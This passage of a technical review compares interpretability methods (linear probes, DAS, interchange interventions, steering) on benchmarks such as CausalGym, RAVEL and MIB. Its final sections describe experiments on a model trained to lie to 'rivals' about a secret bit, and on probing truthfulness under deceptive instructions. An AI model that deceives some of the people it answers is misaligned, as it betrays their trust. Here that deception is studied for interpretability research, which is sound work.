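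In the earlier network whose output depends only on q, editing along the correct direction for p changes nothing, and neither does copying the entire state between inputs that differ only in p. It would be correct to conclude from either result that this network doesn't use p. But in the network that stores p twice, switching off one copy of p also changes nothing, even though that network does use p. A null result therefore can't establish that a network doesn't use p.

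A probe-based edit may leave the output unchanged even if the network uses the property. The probe may have found a direction that the network doesn't use, the edit may have been the wrong size, or the network may represent the property in a form that the probe doesn't capture. An interchange intervention can also leave the output unchanged if the researcher copied activations from the wrong part of the network, or if the base and source inputs lead to the same predicted answer.

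A null result from DAS can mean that the search failed. Sutter and colleagues tried five versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random starting conditions. One learned the name task, but neither a rotation nor a nonlinear map fitted it, and the researchers suspect they had not trained the map well enough. In a run on the smallest model, the map's loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly, so stopping at step 5,000 would have produced a null result.

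In the original DAS experiments on the equality puzzle, searches for the first object's identity did no better than chance, which suggested that the network had discarded it. Sutter and colleagues also got about 50%, even with nonlinear maps, but their further experiments indicate that the hidden state still contains the object's identity and that the maps were too limited to extract it. States with the same equality values lie closer together, which probably makes the individual objects harder to separate.

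Researchers can make a null result more informative by including a positive control, which applies the same edit to a task where the network certainly uses the property. If the edit changes the verb in simple agreement sentences but has no effect on a harder task, a faulty edit is a less likely explanation for the null result. Researchers can also report the largest effect the data still allow. If none of 300 independent trials changes the answer, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

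When a researcher can change a property cleanly in the input, the most direct way to test for non-use is to make that change and see whether the output changes, without intervening on the hidden state. If changing only the subject's number never changes the output across a wide range of sentences, the network's overall response to number is negligible on those sentences, though it might still compute with number internally if two effects cancel out. This test isn't available for a property such as clause membership in the skater sentence, which can't be changed in the input without changing something else. A claim of non-use then has to rest on several different edits to the hidden state failing where a positive control succeeds.

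## Comparisons of the methods on the same tasks

Three benchmarks score these methods on shared tasks: CausalGym (Arora and colleagues), RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and MIB (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). All three copy values from a source run, whichever method found the part to copy, so none of them tests whether it is better to choose a value or to copy one. CausalGym and RAVEL use probes only to supply directions, which they compare with DAS directions. MIB has no supervised probe.

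### How strongly each direction moves the output

CausalGym has 29 tasks, each made of pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Other tasks involve pronouns, words such as "any" that need a negative, and sentences that mislead the reader about their structure. For each task, Arora and colleagues used several methods to learn a direction from 400 examples, then tested each direction on 100 new ones. They did this for nine Pythia language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

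They measure an effect by its log odds-ratio. With "author" in the base and "authors" in the source, it is

score = ln( [P(is)/P(are) before the copy] × [P(are)/P(is) after the copy] )

If "is" is eight times as likely as "are" before the copy, and "are" is eight times as likely as "is" afterwards, the score is ln(8 × 8), or about 4.2. A copy with no effect scores 0. The overall score takes the best token position in each layer and averages over the layers. These are the results for pythia-1b, which has a billion parameters:

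| What the researchers copied | Score | Score after subtracting a control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Probe direction | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Entire state | 4.23 | 4.29 |

The DAS score corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 46,000, and the probe score to a factor of about 39. DAS scores higher than the probe on all 29 tasks, but the gap varies widely. On the three tasks about subject-verb agreement, DAS averages 5.9 and the probe 4.9. The gap is widest for sentences like "While the students dressed, the comedian who told bad jokes", where removing the comma makes it sound as if the students dressed the comedian. On these, DAS scores 22.1 and the probe 2.1.

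Copying the entire state scores only 3.2 on the same sentences. Oddly, one direction has almost seven times the effect of the state it belongs to, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS often exceeds whole-state patching in this way. A higher CausalGym score therefore does not always mean a better description of the model.

The probe's score also depends on how it is trained. On pythia-70m, an ordinary probe scored 1.72. Adding a penalty on the squares of the weights raised the score to as much as 2.70, while a penalty on their absolute values lowered it to 0.75 or less. Arora and colleagues tuned the penalty, so their comparison uses a fairly strong probe.

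### The control task with arbitrary words

DAS is the only method in CausalGym that uses the model's output during training, so it might force an effect through a direction the model does not normally use. To measure this, Arora and colleagues replaced the two answers in every task with "dog" and "give". In one task, "John walked because" should continue with "he" and "Jane walked because" with "she". In the control version, DAS has to make the model produce "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she", although these words are unrelated to the names.

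They subtract the control score from the original score at each layer and position before computing the overall result. They call this result selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity that Canby and colleagues measure with validation probes.

After the subtraction, the probe scores 4.24 and DAS 3.34, and the probe leads on 19 of the 29 tasks. The probe also overtakes DAS in every other model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS stays ahead in the three smaller models, though only by 2.87 to 2.86 on pythia-70m. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's output during training.

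The probe's score rises after the subtraction because some of its control scores are negative. The largest rise, from 5.6 to 11.4, is on a task where "What the young man did was" should continue with "make", and "What the young man ate was" with "for". The control words are probably not neutral, since "give" is a verb and "dog" is a noun. If "dog" is the control answer for "did", a copy that correctly makes a verb more likely will also favour "give" and count as a failure. The probe still averages higher without this task and a longer version of it (3.86, against 3.33 for DAS), so the reversal does not depend on these two tasks.

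A harder problem is that the control measures something different for each method. A probe learns only which class a sentence belongs to, so renaming the answers leaves its direction unchanged. DAS is retrained to find a new direction that produces "dog" and "give". Its control score measures how strongly training can make the model produce these new answers, but not how much of the effect on the original task came about in the same way. Subtracting the control score is therefore better understood as a penalty for flexibility than as an estimate of the direction's true effect.

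Although their scores differ, DAS and probes largely agree on which positions matter in each layer. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", for instance, the model must use information from "No" to continue with "any". In pythia-1b this information moves first to "that", then to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Researchers who only want to know where the model keeps a feature would therefore usually get the same answer from either method. But DAS also found effects in the model before training, so an effect that only DAS finds is weak evidence that the model has learned the feature.

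### How well each part isolates one attribute

Copying the entire state scores 4.29 after the subtraction, slightly more than the probe and well above DAS. It scores this high because the two sentences in a CausalGym pair differ in only one feature, so copying too much doesn't lower the score. In RAVEL, by contrast, the source and base differ in many attributes.

Huang and colleagues ran RAVEL on Llama-2-7B, with questions about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose a researcher looks for the part of the state that holds a city's continent. Copying this part from "Tokyo is a large city" into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia". Copying the same part into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The benchmark has a score for each requirement:

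- Cause is the share of copies after which the target attribute takes the source's value.
- Isolation is the share of copies after which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over the other attributes.

The final score is the average of the Cause and Isolation scores. An edit that did nothing would get almost 100% for Isolation and close to 0% for Cause, or about 50% overall, because the benchmark mostly uses questions that the model already answers correctly. The results below come from the best layer for each method, on entities or question wordings that did not appear in training.

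| Method | New entities | New contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Entire state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned selection of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial probe learns a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict, while a linear classifier is trained to predict the attribute from what remains. Like an ordinary probe, the adversarial probe learns only from labels.

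The probe's average scores are close to what an edit with no effect would get, but its copies may still have had an effect, because middling scores for both Cause and isolation give the same average. In general, copying more dimensions raised Cause and lowered isolation. DAS's lead of 6 to 8 points is therefore fairly modest, but it suggests that DAS found a better compromise between the two.

#### Adding an isolation objective

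Ordinary DAS trains only on copies that should change the target attribute, so the training loss does not penalize a "continent" subspace that also carries the time zone. In Llama-2-7B, copying the continent subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

Multi-task DAS adds a second kind of training example, in which the question is about another attribute and the answer should stay the same. With n other attributes, the loss is

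L = L_cause + (1/n) × (L_iso,1 + … + L_iso,n)

Each L_iso term grows when a copy disturbs one of the other attributes, so gradient descent can turn the subspace away from those attributes. Adding these terms raised the score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new contexts. It also helped the method that selects neurons, but by less (1.5 and 4.1 points). The improvement therefore comes at least partly from the training examples, and a method trained on unsuitable pairs can look worse than it is.

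The results also depended on the layer. For a city's country, multi-task DAS already had a fairly high Cause score at layer 8, but its isolation score was only about 0.5. The isolation score rose to 0.8 by layer 16. Someone who looked only at layer 8 might have concluded that the model cannot separate a city's country from its other attributes.

#### Pairs that no method separated

None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Changing one attribute in either pair also changed the other, even with the isolation objective. Language and continent, however, were separable.

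Country and language might be hard to separate because one usually predicts the other. Huang and colleagues describe latitude and longitude as less correlated than some other pairs, so this explanation works less well for them. But the answers to both come from the same set of numbers, and the model may use some of the same computations to produce them.

The agreement between five methods makes it less likely that the search failed. However, all five changed the state at the last token of the city's name, and none could use a nonlinear map. The attributes might be separable at another token or in a form that these methods can't isolate. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a linear part of the state at this position can't separate them.

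### Variables in longer computations

MIB extends the comparison to variables that a model might compute on the way to an answer. Mueller and colleagues use IIA as the score. In their multiple-choice tasks, the causal model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. In their arithmetic task, the variable is the carry. For example, copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

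The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first number in each cell is the average over layers, and the one in brackets is for the best layer.

| Variable | DAS | Learned selection of neurons | Entire state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option (science questions) | 74% (84%) | 69% (82%) | 47% (72%) |
| Letter of the correct option (science questions) | 88% (99%) | 85% (100%) | 68% (100%) |
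| Carry in addition | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 35% (45%) |
| City's continent | 75% (83%) | 68% (80%) | 53% (62%) |
| City's country | 58% (64%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (53%) |
| City's language | 63% (70%) | 58% (64%) | 47% (57%) |

DAS has the highest average for every variable here, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that it is the best method overall. Its advantage is less clear for a researcher who needs only one good layer. Copying the entire state moves the answer letter perfectly at its best layer, probably because the state at that layer holds little else that affects the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, selecting neurons also beat DAS on the answer letter, 99% to 94%.

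The percentages for cities also make the methods look more successful than they are. Half of the questions are about an attribute that the copy should leave unchanged, so copying nothing would already get about 50%. The 58% for a city's country is only about 8 points above that.

No method did well on the carry. Mueller and colleagues describe the results for Gemma-2-2B as chance-level and see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form.

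#### Newer results

Mueller and colleagues kept the benchmark open to new methods, and a public competition later in 2025 produced higher scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team added nonlinear functions to the training of DAS. The simpler of the team's two versions raised the average IIA in Llama-3.1-8B from 75 to 84% for continent, from 58 to 70% for country and from 63 to 72% for language. On the carry, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

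Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method may learn a variable itself instead of finding it in the model, a problem that Sutter and colleagues proved in general form. This is less worrying here because the more complex version used its extra network only during training and scored about the same as the simpler version. However, the competition included no test on models with random weights, and Arad and colleagues call for more controls.

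A method that finds its features without a causal model has also performed about as well as DAS on some variables. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes MFA, which breaks down activations by their local geometry and uses the causal model only afterwards, to select the relevant components. MFA beat DAS on a city's continent, and in Llama-3.1-8B it came within two points of DAS on the other two attributes. Since MFA does not fit its components to intervention outcomes, this is some evidence that the model's activations already separate these attributes about as well as DAS does.

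### The same direction with different values

A test of whether copied values work better than chosen ones would have to keep the model, sentence, layer and direction the same and change only the value written along that direction. It could compare the outputs for the source's value, the average for plural subjects, and the larger value that AlterRep gives with α = 4. None of the three benchmarks includes this test, and direct tests of this kind seem rare.

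Muratore and Mathis came close to comparing the two methods on their addition task, where a trained controller's edits succeeded more often than copied values. But the controller had learned which values would produce the requested answer, while a probe gives a researcher only a boundary between two classes and perhaps the average of each.

One can try to compare the methods using results from separate studies. Khorasani and colleagues applied AlterRep to several CausalGym tasks, including one with sentences like "The guard behind the managers is". In Pythia-70M, their validation probe gave the new subject number an average probability of only 0.50 after the edit. For the same model and task, Arora and colleagues copied real values along a probe direction and got a log odds-ratio of 4.66, close to the 4.96 from copying the entire state.

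These results do not show that copying was better. Khorasani and colleagues edited the last layer and scored the state with a probe, while Arora and colleagues averaged over all layers and scored the model's next word. Each team also trained its own classifiers, and Khorasani and colleagues report that their classifiers' accuracy fell to about 70% on some Pythia-70M tasks, which made the edits unstable. In Llama-3-8B, AlterRep reached 0.95 on the same task. A poor direction could therefore explain the result in Pythia-70M, regardless of the value the researchers wrote along it.

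For a property with two values, the formula suggests that writing the plural average should have nearly the same effect as copying a value from a plural sentence, since the copied values scatter around that average. AlterRep with α = 4 writes values several times larger than normal, so its results could differ a great deal.

### Relative clauses and filler-gap sentences

Studies of related grammatical structures allow a looser comparison. In the AlterRep experiment on BERT, directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) used DAS to look for shared structure in a wider family of sentences.

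In "I know who the man liked", the filler "who" stands for the object of "liked" and leaves a gap after the verb, so the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" has no filler and needs an object such as "him". The researchers trained a one-dimensional DAS direction to switch the model between ending the sentence and adding an object. They then tested it on other constructions, such as "It was the boy that the man liked" and relative clauses like "The boy who the man liked". There were seven constructions in all.

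In Pythia-1.4B, directions trained on some constructions also worked on those left out of training, and the two larger models gave similar results. A control task used the same answers, a full stop or "him", but made them depend on whether the verb takes an object ("ran" or "liked"). The directions had much less effect there, so they were not just making a full stop more likely. Transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people or both about things. It was noticeably weaker for relative clauses and embedded questions than for the other constructions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that directions from frequent constructions, such as questions, tend to transfer to rare ones.

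Both experiments suggest that language models partly share a representation across related constructions. They do not show which method is better, because almost everything else differs:

| | AlterRep experiment | DAS experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT, which reads the words on both sides | Pythia, which reads only the earlier words |
| Property | Whether a word is inside a relative clause | Whether a filler is waiting for a gap |
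| Output | Singular or plural verb | Whether an object follows |
| Part of the state | Eight directions | One direction |
| Value | Set by reflection, with α = 4 | Copied from a source run |

AlterRep's edits changed verb agreement, whereas the filler-gap directions had little effect on agreement, which Boguraev and colleagues used as a second control. These results are compatible because the sentences in each control pair, such as "The boy that the man liked is" and "The boys that the man liked are", have the same clause structure. A direction that carried only this structure would have about the same value in both sentences, so copying it would change nothing. The control shows that the direction does not carry the subject's number, but it does not test whether the model uses clause structure to choose the verb.

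CausalGym compares directions more closely by testing both a probe and DAS on sentences such as "I know what the uncle grabbed". In pythia-1b, DAS scored 10.7, the probe 3.6 and the entire state 3.7, so the probe direction had almost the full effect of the state. With the control subtracted, the probe scored 2.5 and DAS 1.2. Both methods support the claim that the model uses the filler.

Khorasani and colleagues applied AlterRep to several filler-gap tasks too, but scored the edits only with validation probes. On one task, the edits to Llama-3-8B scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.52 for selectivity, which measured whether they left the type of the most recent preposition unchanged. These scores cannot be compared with a log odds-ratio. Deciding between the methods would require applying AlterRep and DAS to the same Pythia model on the same sentences and measuring the effect of each on the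 model's next word.

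## Why a direction that predicts a property can have no effect

In their birth-year experiment, Emneby and colleagues found that the probe that best fitted the data had no useful effect on the model's answers. They attribute this to least squares, which can give far too much weight to directions along which the hidden states hardly vary. A penalty on large weights reduces the problem.

### How a quiet direction gets a large weight

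Any collection of hidden states has principal directions, which are mutually perpendicular and along which the projections are uncorrelated. Take one such direction. Let zⱼ be the projection of the j-th hidden state onto it, and let fⱼ be the target for that state, such as a person's birth year, with both shifted to average zero. Because the projections are uncorrelated, least squares can choose the weight for each direction separately. The weight w on this direction minimizes

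Σ(w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the ridge penalty, which makes large weights costly, and λ sets its strength. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

2Σzⱼ(w zⱼ − fⱼ) + 2λw = 0

Solving for w, and dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here the variance is that of the projection, and the covariance is between the projection and the target.

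An unregularized probe has λ = 0, so its weight on a direction is the covariance divided by the variance alone. In a sample of size n, a direction unrelated to birth years still has some covariance with them by chance. If the projection has standard deviation σ_v and the target has σ_f, this covariance is typically about σ_v σ_f/√n. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows as σ_v shrinks.

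Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a variance of one. Compare a quiet direction whose covariance is pure noise with a direction that really carries the property:

| | Noise direction | Real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the projection | 0.01 | 2 |
| Covariance with the target | 0.00011 | 1 |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.19 |

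Without a penalty, the noise direction gets more than four times the weight of the real one. The penalty adds λ/n = 1.25 to both variances, which greatly increases a variance of 0.0001 but makes little difference to a variance of 4.

The oversized weight on the noise direction hardly affects the predictions, because that direction typically contributes only 1.12 × 0.01 = 0.011 to a prediction, while the real direction contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. But an intervention moves the activation along the probe's weight vector, and the noise direction accounts for 95% of that vector's squared length. Scaled to length one, the vector is (0.976, 0.218), with the noise component first.

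We can copy the projection on this direction between two inputs that differ by 2 in the real direction and not at all in the noise direction. Their projections differ by 0.218 × 2 = 0.436, so the copy adds 0.436 × (0.976, 0.218) = (0.426, 0.095) to the base state. The real coordinate moves by 0.095 when it should move by 2. The noise coordinate moves by more than 40 standard deviations, even though the copied projection came from an actual input. If later layers ignore the noise direction, the copy has almost no effect on the output.

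Editing the activation so that the probe predicts a chosen value fails for the same reason. The shortest edit that raises the probe's prediction by 1 moves the real coordinate by 0.19. An edit to the real coordinate alone would have to move it by 4 to produce the same increase.

### The two testbeds

Emneby and colleagues looked for this failure in Llama-2-7B and in a small transformer trained on a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. This one has three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, the transformer has to track the probability of each state given the symbols so far, and the probe's target is these three probabilities. The testbed is useful because the correct prediction for any set of probabilities can be calculated from the definition of the process.

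In the table, probe loss is the mean squared error in predicting the target, and intervention loss is the mean squared error between the output after an edit and the correct output. For Llama, the output is the decade of birth, from 0 to 9. DAS does not train a probe, so its probe loss comes from a linear readout fitted afterwards.

| Testbed | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
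|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Unregularized probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Hidden Markov model | Ridge probe (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden Markov model | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.3 | 0° |

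In both testbeds, the unregularized probe gives the best predictions but the worst interventions. On the hidden Markov model, the ridge probe's prediction error is about 40 times larger than the unregularized probe's, but its intervention error is about 110 times smaller. The ridge probes also lie fairly close to the DAS directions, although they were trained on labels alone. DAS is an imperfect standard because it can find effects that the network does not normally produce, but here two quite different training procedures led to similar directions.

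The testbeds also differ in how the new value is set. In the hidden Markov experiment, the researchers write in probabilities they choose, while in the Llama experiment they copy a value from another person's run. The unregularized probe fails in both, so copying a real value does not make a bad direction work. The comparison can't show which way of setting the value is better, because the networks and targets also differ.

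#### Checking the explanation

In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, about what chance would produce. Emneby and colleagues copied values along individual principal directions and found that most of the unregularized probe's weight was on directions where copying barely changed the output. Directions that have no effect alone might have one together, so the researchers also ran DAS within the space of the 100 most heavily weighted directions and found no effective combination. However, these 100 directions held only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the test does not cover the whole probe.

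Sampling noise cannot explain the hidden Markov result, because the data consisted of every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by its probability. Even so, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. The formula explains why even a small covariance along such a direction would produce a large weight, but Emneby and colleagues leave open where the covariance came from.

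A common safeguard is to test a probe on examples it did not see in training. This works in Llama, where the unregularized probe's loss rises from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's loss barely changes. On the hidden Markov model, the unregularized probe predicts new examples about ten times better than the ridge probe, but its direction still has no effect. A researcher who chose λ by prediction on new examples would not have picked the value that worked best for interventions.

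Picking the direction along which the states vary most is not enough either. Llama's top principal direction has a variance of 25,570, but the best ridge probe gives it little weight. As the ridge penalty λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the states' covariances with the target, so a high-variance direction unrelated to the target gets no weight. Too large a penalty also raises intervention loss, which was lowest at an intermediate λ in both testbeds.

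Emneby and colleagues chose that λ from about a dozen candidates by looking at intervention outcomes, so the ridge probe's success is not evidence that labels alone are enough to find a usable direction. Their theory covers regression on continuous targets, and they tested only one language model. They also controlled that model only partially. The typical error fell from about 3.7 decades without an effective edit to 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with DAS. Some of the remaining error may come from birth years that Llama has not learned, because the researchers scored its answers against the true years.

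### The same tension in classifiers

Most probes for language models are classifiers, to which the derivation does not directly apply. There is related evidence for them, though. In CausalGym, a penalty on the squares of a probe's weights strengthened its effect on the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a whole range of classifiers in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Along each principal direction of the variation within a class, their weight is

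w ∝ difference between the class averages / (variance within a class + λ)

A small λ gives a direction that separates the classes well, much as a typical trained classifier does. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference between the two classes' averages.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how well each direction detected a property and how strongly it steered the model when all pushes disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, detection worked best with λ near the average variance per dimension, while steering worked best with λ 10 to 316 times as large. The best λ for detection differed from the best λ for steering in all three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property.

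For truthfulness, the direction that detected best steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference between the averages. For sentiment, the direction at the same λ steered 76 to 100% as strongly at first, but only 22 to 54% when the researchers detected and steered sentiment on the same texts. These probes, which already had some regularization, were weaker than they could have been, but they still had an effect, unlike the birth-year probe.

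Sadeghi and Becker also describe a cause that more data would not remove. A good classifier can put weight on a part of the state that carries no information about the property, because that part helps cancel noise. Suppose neuron 1 holds the property plus a random disturbance, and neuron 2 holds only the disturbance. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers the property exactly, so the best probe gives them equal and opposite weights. The property changes only neuron 1, but an edit along the probe direction lowers neuron 2 as much as it raises neuron 1. If later layers use only neuron 1, the change to neuron 2 has no effect.

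### Restricting a probe to directions with a large effect

Regularization favours directions that vary a lot, in the hope that the network uses them. Researchers can also measure how strongly each direction affects the output. Shafran and Geva (2026) did this for four language models and 50 concepts in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They found that the models' sensitivity to small changes was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the dimensions. Most directions in a hidden state therefore have little effect on the next words, whether or not a probe can read a property from them.

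Shafran and Geva build what they call a causal probe. They first find the 128 directions to which the output is most sensitive, averaged over many texts about the concept and many neutral ones. They then train an ordinary linear probe, but project it back into the space of these directions after each training step. The labels therefore determine only how the probe combines these directions. Unlike DAS, the training doesn't test whether an edit produces the intended answer.

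| Model | Median improvement in steering over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

The steering score combines how strongly the generated text expresses the concept with how fluent it is. Median detection accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of the weight in ordinary probes was evidently on directions that helped little with detection and not at all with steering. But causal probes often did no better than the difference between the class averages, which is far simpler to compute.

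The same work explains why a direction can have an effect in one sentence and none in another. For a small push, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is the product of three factors:

change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's word scores overall. Alignment is how well those changes match the concept's words. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability that these words already have. It is 0.5 when P is 50% and 0.01 when P is 0.01%, so the same push would have about one-fiftieth of the effect in the second case if the other factors stayed equal.

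In tests on ordinary web text, effects were 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the push could suppress the concept. The most effective direction for a concept also varied widely between texts. A researcher who gets no effect should therefore check that the expected answer was plausible in the test sentences before concluding that the direction is at fault.

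### Splitting a truth probe into features

The truthfulness probe that Tiwari and colleagues split into features was not inert: removing its whole direction changed 18% of the model's true-or-false answers. The network that supplied the features, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites a hidden state as a sum of feature directions, only some of which are active at a time. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately

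w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

Ranking the features by w·dᵢ, their alignment with the probe, had little in common with ranking them by how sensitive the model's answer is to each one. The rank correlation was 0.10, and the two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is far more than chance would produce, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were still not among those to which the model's answer is most sensitive.

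Alignment is a poor guide partly because it leaves out the feature's activation, fᵢ. A feature that is never active contributes nothing even if it lines up perfectly with the probe, just as a quiet direction can have a large weight and contribute little to a prediction. Tiwari and colleagues trained a method for selecting features that also took activation into account. Removing its top 16 features changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. So the probe contained useful information about what the model used, but the weights alone did not reveal it.

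Removing features did not make the model more honest. The researchers told the model to answer deceptively, then removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists. This changed 86 of 800 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features therefore influence which answer the model gives, but the experiment does not show that they control whether it lies.

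Tiwari and colleagues left a second probe, trained by logistic regression, out of their main analysis because its features depended so much on regularization. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100% at every regularization strength they tried. But when they compared its 30 most important features under the strongest penalty with the top 30 under no penalty, only 7% of the features in the combined lists appeared in both. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either set.

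### Readable in one place, used in another

Whether a direction that predicts a property also has an effect can depend on where in the network a researcher looks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counted from 1 to 10 black shapes on a grid with perfect accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a hidden state for each one at every layer. It also has a summary token, whose state collects information from the patches for the final answer.

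Huang and Chang took an image with two objects, A and B, and made a second image by removing B. They then copied the state of A's patch from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this switched the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy switched it from 2 to 1. Although A appears in both images, its patch evidently carried information about the total number of objects.

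Linear probes told a different story about where the count was:

| Part of the network | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does copying the state change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes, with about 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

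Using a probe alone, a researcher would have chosen the object patches in the final layers over those in the middle layers, even though only changes to the middle-layer patches affected the output. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the patches to the summary token. Changing the summary token there has little effect because later layers keep writing to it. The transfer is over by the final layers, so changing a patch then is too late to affect the output.

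The weak reading in the middle patches may be partly because the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, whereas copying the patches only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. With three or four objects, copying the middle patches moved the answer in the right direction but often fell short of the correct total, so the patches seem to carry a rough count. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all from one trained model.

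### When steering changes nothing

Several studies from 2026 report that steering along a readable direction had no useful effect. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, examined medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning, which Liu calls "overthinking". A linear probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%.

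Liu tried 29 ways of adding fixed vectors to the model's hidden states, and none reliably improved its accuracy on 1,273 questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. As a positive control, Liu used the same software to steer the model towards refusing requests, and that worked. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, the vectors changed 38 to 56% of the answers, but not reliably for the better.

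The model still appears to use the direction, since removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Liu suggests that the signal for overthinking overlaps with computation the model needs, or that the direction is necessary for correct reasoning. A learned nonlinear edit raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and Liu did not test DAS. The null result therefore applies to fixed linear pushes and provides little evidence about other edits.

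The probe's modest score may also be part of the explanation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares three directions, from different models, for another behaviour, capitulation. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to set a threshold, but even the one with the lowest score had passed a test of statistical significance.

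Even when a probe predicts a property perfectly, changing the hidden state along its direction may have almost no effect on the model's answers. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation identified the bit perfectly. Yet adding the probe's direction to the hidden state made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical hidden state.

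In one comparison, a probe that was worse at predicting the truth gave more control over the model's answers. In conversations with allies, the secret bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on these is confounded, like the one trained only on (0,0) and (1,1) in the P AND Q network. Jayabahu compared both probes' directions in a Gemma model that was instructed to lie to rivals but not trained in the game. When the secret bit was 1, pushing along the ally-only direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16 and 93%, while pushing along the better probe's direction moved it only between 37 and 52%. The ally-only direction may represent something closer to the answer than to the bit, in which case a probe can look more causal because it is confounded.

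The failure in the trained model does not show that the model ignores the secret bit. Jayabahu steered at a depth where the ally-only probe already followed the prescribed answer, so the model may have used the bit in earlier layers and kept a readable copy, much like the final object patches in the counting model. The direction did have an effect in a trained Qwen2.5-14B, where a push 2.18 times as long as a typical hidden state raised the share of truthful answers to 57% when the bit was 1. But Jayabahu pushed every trial the same way, so this increase could come from a general bias towards answering "1" rather than a change in what the model represents as true.

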